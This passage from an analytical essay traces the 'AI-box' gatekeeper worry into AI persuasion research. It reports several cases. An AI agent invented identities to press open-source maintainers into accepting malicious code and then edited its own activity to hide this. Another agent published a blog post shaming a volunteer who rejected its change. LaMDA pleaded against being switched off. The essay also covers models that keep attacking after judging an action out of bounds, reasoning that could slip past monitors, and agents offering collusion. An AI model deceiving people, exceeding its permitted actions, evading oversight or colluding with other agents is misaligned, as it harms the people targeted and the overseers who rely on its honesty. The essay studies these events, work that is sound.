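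The gatekeeper scenario also reached research on extraterrestrial life. *Interstellar communication. IX. Message decontamination is impossible* (2018) imagines that a message from aliens contains an AI. People run it on an isolated computer on the Moon, with bombs ready to destroy it. The AI brings up a guard's daughter, who is dying of cancer. A cult might form around its promises, and perhaps a majority of the public would want it released. The scenario was still reaching new readers in the year when Brundage and colleagues wrote about propaganda and fraud, which suggests that the shift was not simply a single group exchanging one worry for the other.

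The persuasion experiments grew out of different work. None of the 63 references in the preprint of the *Science* study, or the 74 in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, is to Yudkowsky, Bostrom or the AI-box experiment. Akbulut and colleagues don't cite them either, and take their idea of manipulation largely from moral philosophers. The informality of Yudkowsky's web page can't fully explain the omission, because *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* cites Sam Altman's social media post about superhuman persuasion.

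Burtell and Woodside provide an indirect link, since both papers led by Hackenburg cite them. Burtell and Woodside, then at Yale, worried that AI might become more persuasive than 99% of humans. People might then adopt the beliefs of the machines, or of the few people who ran them, and humanity could gradually lose control of its future. They cited Bostrom's *Superintelligence* on the risk that powerful AI poses to human autonomy, and thanked the AI safety researchers Dan Hendrycks and Owain Evans for comments. But they didn't mention the AI-box experiment, and their scenario doesn't require a boxed AI or a guard. The preprint of the *Science* study cites their paper as one of 13 sources for a sentence about widespread fears.

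We can't tell what someone has read from a missing citation, and it would be surprising if nobody at the UK AI Security Institute had heard of the game. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* also warns that a misaligned AI might influence the people who audit it, and cites five papers on this and related problems. Dario Amodei co-wrote one of them, *AI safety via debate* (2018), and also worked on the malicious-use report that year. So these researchers knew about the danger to an AI's overseers, but they learned of it from later alignment research, or at least chose to cite that research for it.

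### One worry or two communities?

Inside the companies, the older worry does seem to have widened. Barnes, who knew the AI-box games, commented on the proposal by Shevlane and colleagues to test models for manipulation. Akbulut and colleagues built on a 2024 paper whose authors included Toby Shevlane and Matija Franklin. Franklin had earlier worked with Stuart Armstrong, who co-wrote the Oracle AI paper. These people didn't all share one view, but the connections between them make it hard to argue that company tests of manipulation came entirely from outside the older community.

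A second research community developed in universities, mostly separately from the first, though the two now meet at AI companies and government institutes. The reference lists of four of its papers show little sign that it inherited the gatekeeper claim. Four lists are too few to establish the history of a whole field, but the *Science* study and the contest with expert humans are central enough that at least one of them should have cited the AI-box experiment if it had been an important influence.

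If this is right, the lack of gatekeeper experiments is very little evidence about whether the gatekeeper claim is true. Most political scientists who study AI persuasion never rejected the claim, because they were studying a different question. They could easily run a test on determined gatekeepers, but they have little reason to think of it. Yudkowsky would immediately understand the point of the test, but he no longer expects companies to use a gatekeeper and now argues that they shouldn't build the AI at all.

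## Where does the worry about persuading one person survive?

OpenAI removed persuasion from its Preparedness Framework in April 2025, but the document still covers social engineering, which the company had counted as part of persuasion in 2023. Social engineering now falls under long-range autonomy, one of the framework's research categories. OpenAI defines this as a model's ability to carry out a long series of actions, such as a cyberattack, without a human directing it. The definition includes "successful social engineering attacks when needed".

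OpenAI's reason for dropping persuasion doesn't apply here. To meet the company's five criteria, persuasion had to create a risk of severe harm itself. In long-range autonomy, the cyberattack causes the harm, and deceiving an employee is only one step towards it. Deception is also OpenAI's first example in another research category, undermining safeguards. OpenAI says some research categories cause no direct harm but could weaken the safeguards it relies on elsewhere. A model that persuaded an engineer to switch off its monitoring would fit that description.

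None of these categories sets a threshold for persuasive ability, though. For long-range autonomy, OpenAI proposes requiring a report on safeguards against misalignment when a model reaches the high or critical level in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity or self-improvement. A model could become far better at persuading its overseers without triggering this requirement.

The same worry appears in several other places. Google DeepMind's thresholds for stealth and situational awareness cover a model that might undermine human control, and the people supervising it would be obvious targets of manipulation. The European Code of Practice mentions manipulation of "high-stakes decision-makers". In 2024 Anthropic's researchers tested whether a model could steer people towards a bad business decision without making them suspicious.

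*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* mentions auditors, whose judgement a misaligned AI might influence. These auditors are a modern version of the gatekeeper. An auditor may be easier to mislead than Yudkowsky's gatekeeper, who had to release the AI knowingly. The auditor only has to wrongly conclude that the AI is safe, and can then approve it in good conscience.

### Lemoine's campaign for LaMDA

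Blake Lemoine, a Google engineer, came to believe that LaMDA was sentient and told his managers. In June 2022 he published an edited transcript in which LaMDA's replies described a deep fear of being turned off. He wanted Google to ask for LaMDA's consent before experimenting on it, and he invited a lawyer to talk to it. Google said the evidence didn't support his claims and fired him in July.

LaMDA's plea resembles the one that won pinkgothic's game, but there is little reason to think LaMDA was pursuing a goal. Google had trained it to hold engaging conversations, and language models tend to go along with whatever a user seems to assume. Early in the transcript, Lemoine said he assumed LaMDA would like more people at Google to know it was sentient, and asked whether that was true. A model that simply went along with that assumption could have produced much the same conversation.

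Lemoine gave way in the sense that he changed his mind and acted on it. He lost his job as a result, which is more than any gatekeeper in the AI-box games is known to have lost. But he was never LaMDA's gatekeeper, so his case resembles the gatekeeper story mainly in its emotional appeal.

Many other people at Google talked to LaMDA, and none is known to have started a similar campaign, so a study of all of them might have found an average effect close to zero. But if a company lets hundreds of employees talk to a confined AI, and any one of them could release it, the company should worry about the employee most sympathetic to the AI.

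### The UK test that reached real people

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) was testing how well AI agents could break into a simulated computer network. An agent is a model that uses software to work through a task over many steps. The institute had given the agents internet access and switched off some of their safeguards, so the set-up differed from commercial products. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) describes how an agent running on Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real open-source program unrelated to the test.

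Anyone can propose a change to such a program, but a maintainer, often a volunteer, decides whether to accept it. The agent researched the maintainers, invented several identities and used them to press for approval. When someone publicly challenged the change, the agent edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless.

Reuters (2026) identified the challenger as Sinan Can Demir, a computer science student in Texas who had been looking for projects to improve his job prospects. After Demir posted a warning about the code, the agent replied from two accounts, arguing in detail that he was wrong. Demir said the arguments "made me second-guess whether I was wrongly accusing someone". He checked his suspicions with Anthropic's own Claude chatbot and stood by his warning, and the program's creator rejected the change.

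The agent was trying to persuade two people: the creator, who could approve the code, and Demir, who was in the way. Neither gave in, but Demir wavered, and nobody outside knows how close the creator came to giving in, because Reuters couldn't reach them. Demir also didn't know he was arguing with an AI, which is the most important thing for a gatekeeper to know. He told Reuters he assumed it was a human because "it was clearly lying to me".

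The agent's goal came from people, who had asked it to retrieve a protected piece of data from the simulated network. It attacked the real program to try to find a way in, but nobody had told it to deceive anyone. Constantin (2026), in *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, reported Anthropic's explanation that a mistake in the instructions had ruled out the intended route, which made the task very hard or impossible within the rules. That can't be the whole explanation, because AISI saw similar behaviour in some runs where the agent had the instructions it needed. Schneier (2026), in *More Incidents of AIs Going Rogue in Cybersecurity Challenges*, calls such conduct "genie behavior", presumably after the genie who grants a wish in a way the wisher would never have accepted.

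This manipulation fits awkwardly into the companies' categories. No human wanted it, so it wasn't misuse in the usual sense, and AISI found no attempt to break out of the test environment that would make it an escape. Such behaviour was uncommon even in these tests. AISI found unsanctioned actions against real people or organisations in 10 of 122 runs, nine of them with Mythos 5, and the sustained pressure on a maintainer came mostly from a single agent.

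### Did the agent know that its targets were real?

During the test, Mythos 5 called the people it was targeting "personas" and often reasoned that they were part of the exercise. If it sincerely believed they were characters, the incident looks more like a misunderstanding than an attempt to manipulate anyone.

Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) tested this for AISI in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*. They took a summary of the agent's work from just before it submitted the malicious code, and added as many as 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no connection to the test. Then they either let the model continue, with simulated responses so that nothing reached the internet, or asked it directly about the maintainer.

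After about four additions, Mythos 5 usually answered that continuing would harm a real person and was outside the rules. But when it carried on with the task, it attacked in every observed run, even with all 16 additions. When the researchers then added an explicit instruction not to attack, it still did so in 3 of 25 runs. Six of the seven models compared showed some version of this gap between their answers and their actions, although the result depended partly on the wording of the question.

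A simple misunderstanding therefore doesn't explain the behaviour well. Järviniemi and colleagues suggest "motivated reasoning", in which the model favours a conclusion that lets it continue. For example, Mythos 5 inferred that the maintainer was an AI because the project contained a file for AI coding assistants, although many human programmers use such assistants. The evidence isn't conclusive, because a model may also suspect, correctly, that the replay is simulated. The researchers left one model, GPT-6 Astra, out of this part of the study for that reason.

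Anthropic published its own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). According to Constantin, Anthropic called the episode "a serious failure of alignment", and newer Claude models began the same attack far less often when Anthropic replayed the situation. Järviniemi and colleagues are more cautious about one of these models, Opus 5.5, because it more often reasoned that someone might be testing its alignment, and models that suspect this generally don't attack.

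An auditor could wrongly pass a model that behaves well because it recognises the test, even if the model never argues its case. Järviniemi and colleagues also cite Anthropic's analysis of an earlier incident, in which an automated monitor would probably not have flagged Mythos 5 because the model's reasoning made its actions look acceptable. That reasoning could have misled an overseer even if the model didn't write it for anyone else to read.

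### The attack on Scott Shambaugh

In February 2026, an AI agent proposed a small change to speed up Matplotlib, a widely used program for drawing charts. PC Gamer reported that Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer, closed the request because the task was open only to human contributors. The agent responded with a link to a blog post accusing him of prejudice, according to Willison (2026), *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The Decoder reported that the agent's post portrayed Shambaugh as a "threatened gatekeeper", meaning someone who keeps newcomers out to protect his own position.

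Shambaugh wrote in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* that the agent had tried to damage his reputation and shame him into accepting its code, but he didn't give in.

In some respects Shambaugh was closer to Yudkowsky's gatekeeper than Demir or Lemoine was. He knew he was dealing with an AI and exactly what it was requesting, he had the power to grant the request, and he had a rule that required him to refuse. But accepting the change would have done little harm, so the case is weak evidence of how someone would behave if the stakes were high. The agent also tried to punish him for refusing, which is closer to coercion than to persuasion. Yudkowsky's ban on real threats would have ruled this out.

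It is harder to say whether the agent had a goal of its own. Its human operator later came forward, and Slashdot's *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted. But Is This a Warning About AI-Generated Harassment?* (2026) reported that the agent had switched between models from several companies. Shambaugh pointed out that this kept any one company from seeing everything it was doing. The operator then deleted the virtual machine it ran on. A reader of Schneier's *Malicious AI* (2026) objected that nobody can call the agent autonomous without seeing its instructions. The objection is fair, because an operator might have told it to fight back against rejections, in which case a human supplied at least part of the motive. The AISI case is better evidence because the institute had full records and knew what it had asked for.

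### A revival of the old worry, or ordinary pressure?

These cases can be read as the gatekeeper worry starting to come true. In the AISI test, a model worked out that it needed one person's approval to reach its goal, and it lied to get that approval. AISI wrote that such goal-directed deception had, until recently, "been largely theoretical". Research that assumes a human is using the AI to persuade others could easily miss such a model.

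The other reading is that people have always been open to this kind of influence and that nothing superhuman happened. In the 1960s, people confided in ELIZA, a simple program that mostly turned their own statements into questions, and Lemoine was talking to something much more fluent. Human hackers had also tried at least once before to trick a maintainer into accepting malicious code, the security researcher Piergiorgio Ladisa told Reuters. In the best-known case, which came to light in 2024, a contributor spent about two years earning the trust of the overworked volunteer who maintained the program XZ Utils. Other accounts, probably fake, complained about slow progress and pushed the volunteer to share control. He did, and the contributor later planted a back door, which means the attackers did better than Mythos 5, apparently without a superintelligence's help.

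The second reading better explains how the persuasion worked. Sympathy, invented supporters and public shaming are familiar tactics, and the two agents that used such pressure failed. None of the cases tests the gatekeeper claim, because none set a superhuman persuader against someone who had resolved to refuse and had a lot to lose. The cases are also a poor guide to how often people hold out, because they became known through their strangeness or because somebody noticed. A maintainer who was fooled might never find out.

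But the first reading is right about where the manipulation can come from. Vinge and Yudkowsky imagined an AI that wanted its freedom, while Mythos 5 apparently needed only a hard task and a person whose approval would help. Those conditions are much easier to meet, and companies now give agents hard tasks all day. The AI doesn't need to be unusually persuasive either, because it can approach one maintainer after another, and even a small chance of success with each would add up.

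The ordinary reading makes the problem easier to deal with. Mitchell (2026), in *AI agent used fake identities to push malicious code*, reported that the AISI incident led security specialists to warn against approval processes that depend on one person's judgement. If two reviewers each missed 5% of malicious changes and their mistakes were independent, only 0.25% would get past both. In practice the benefit would be smaller, because the same invented supporters can mislead both reviewers. But even a partly independent second reviewer would help, and some of Yudkowsky's critics recommended much the same thing for confined AIs in the early discussions of his game.

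An AI can also be the second reviewer, as Claude was for Demir. This seems to have worked well for him, but relying on it everywhere would be risky. In the AISI test, one agent left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used accounts it had left behind. If the reviewing AI is willing to help the AI under review, the person in charge may still be the only real check.
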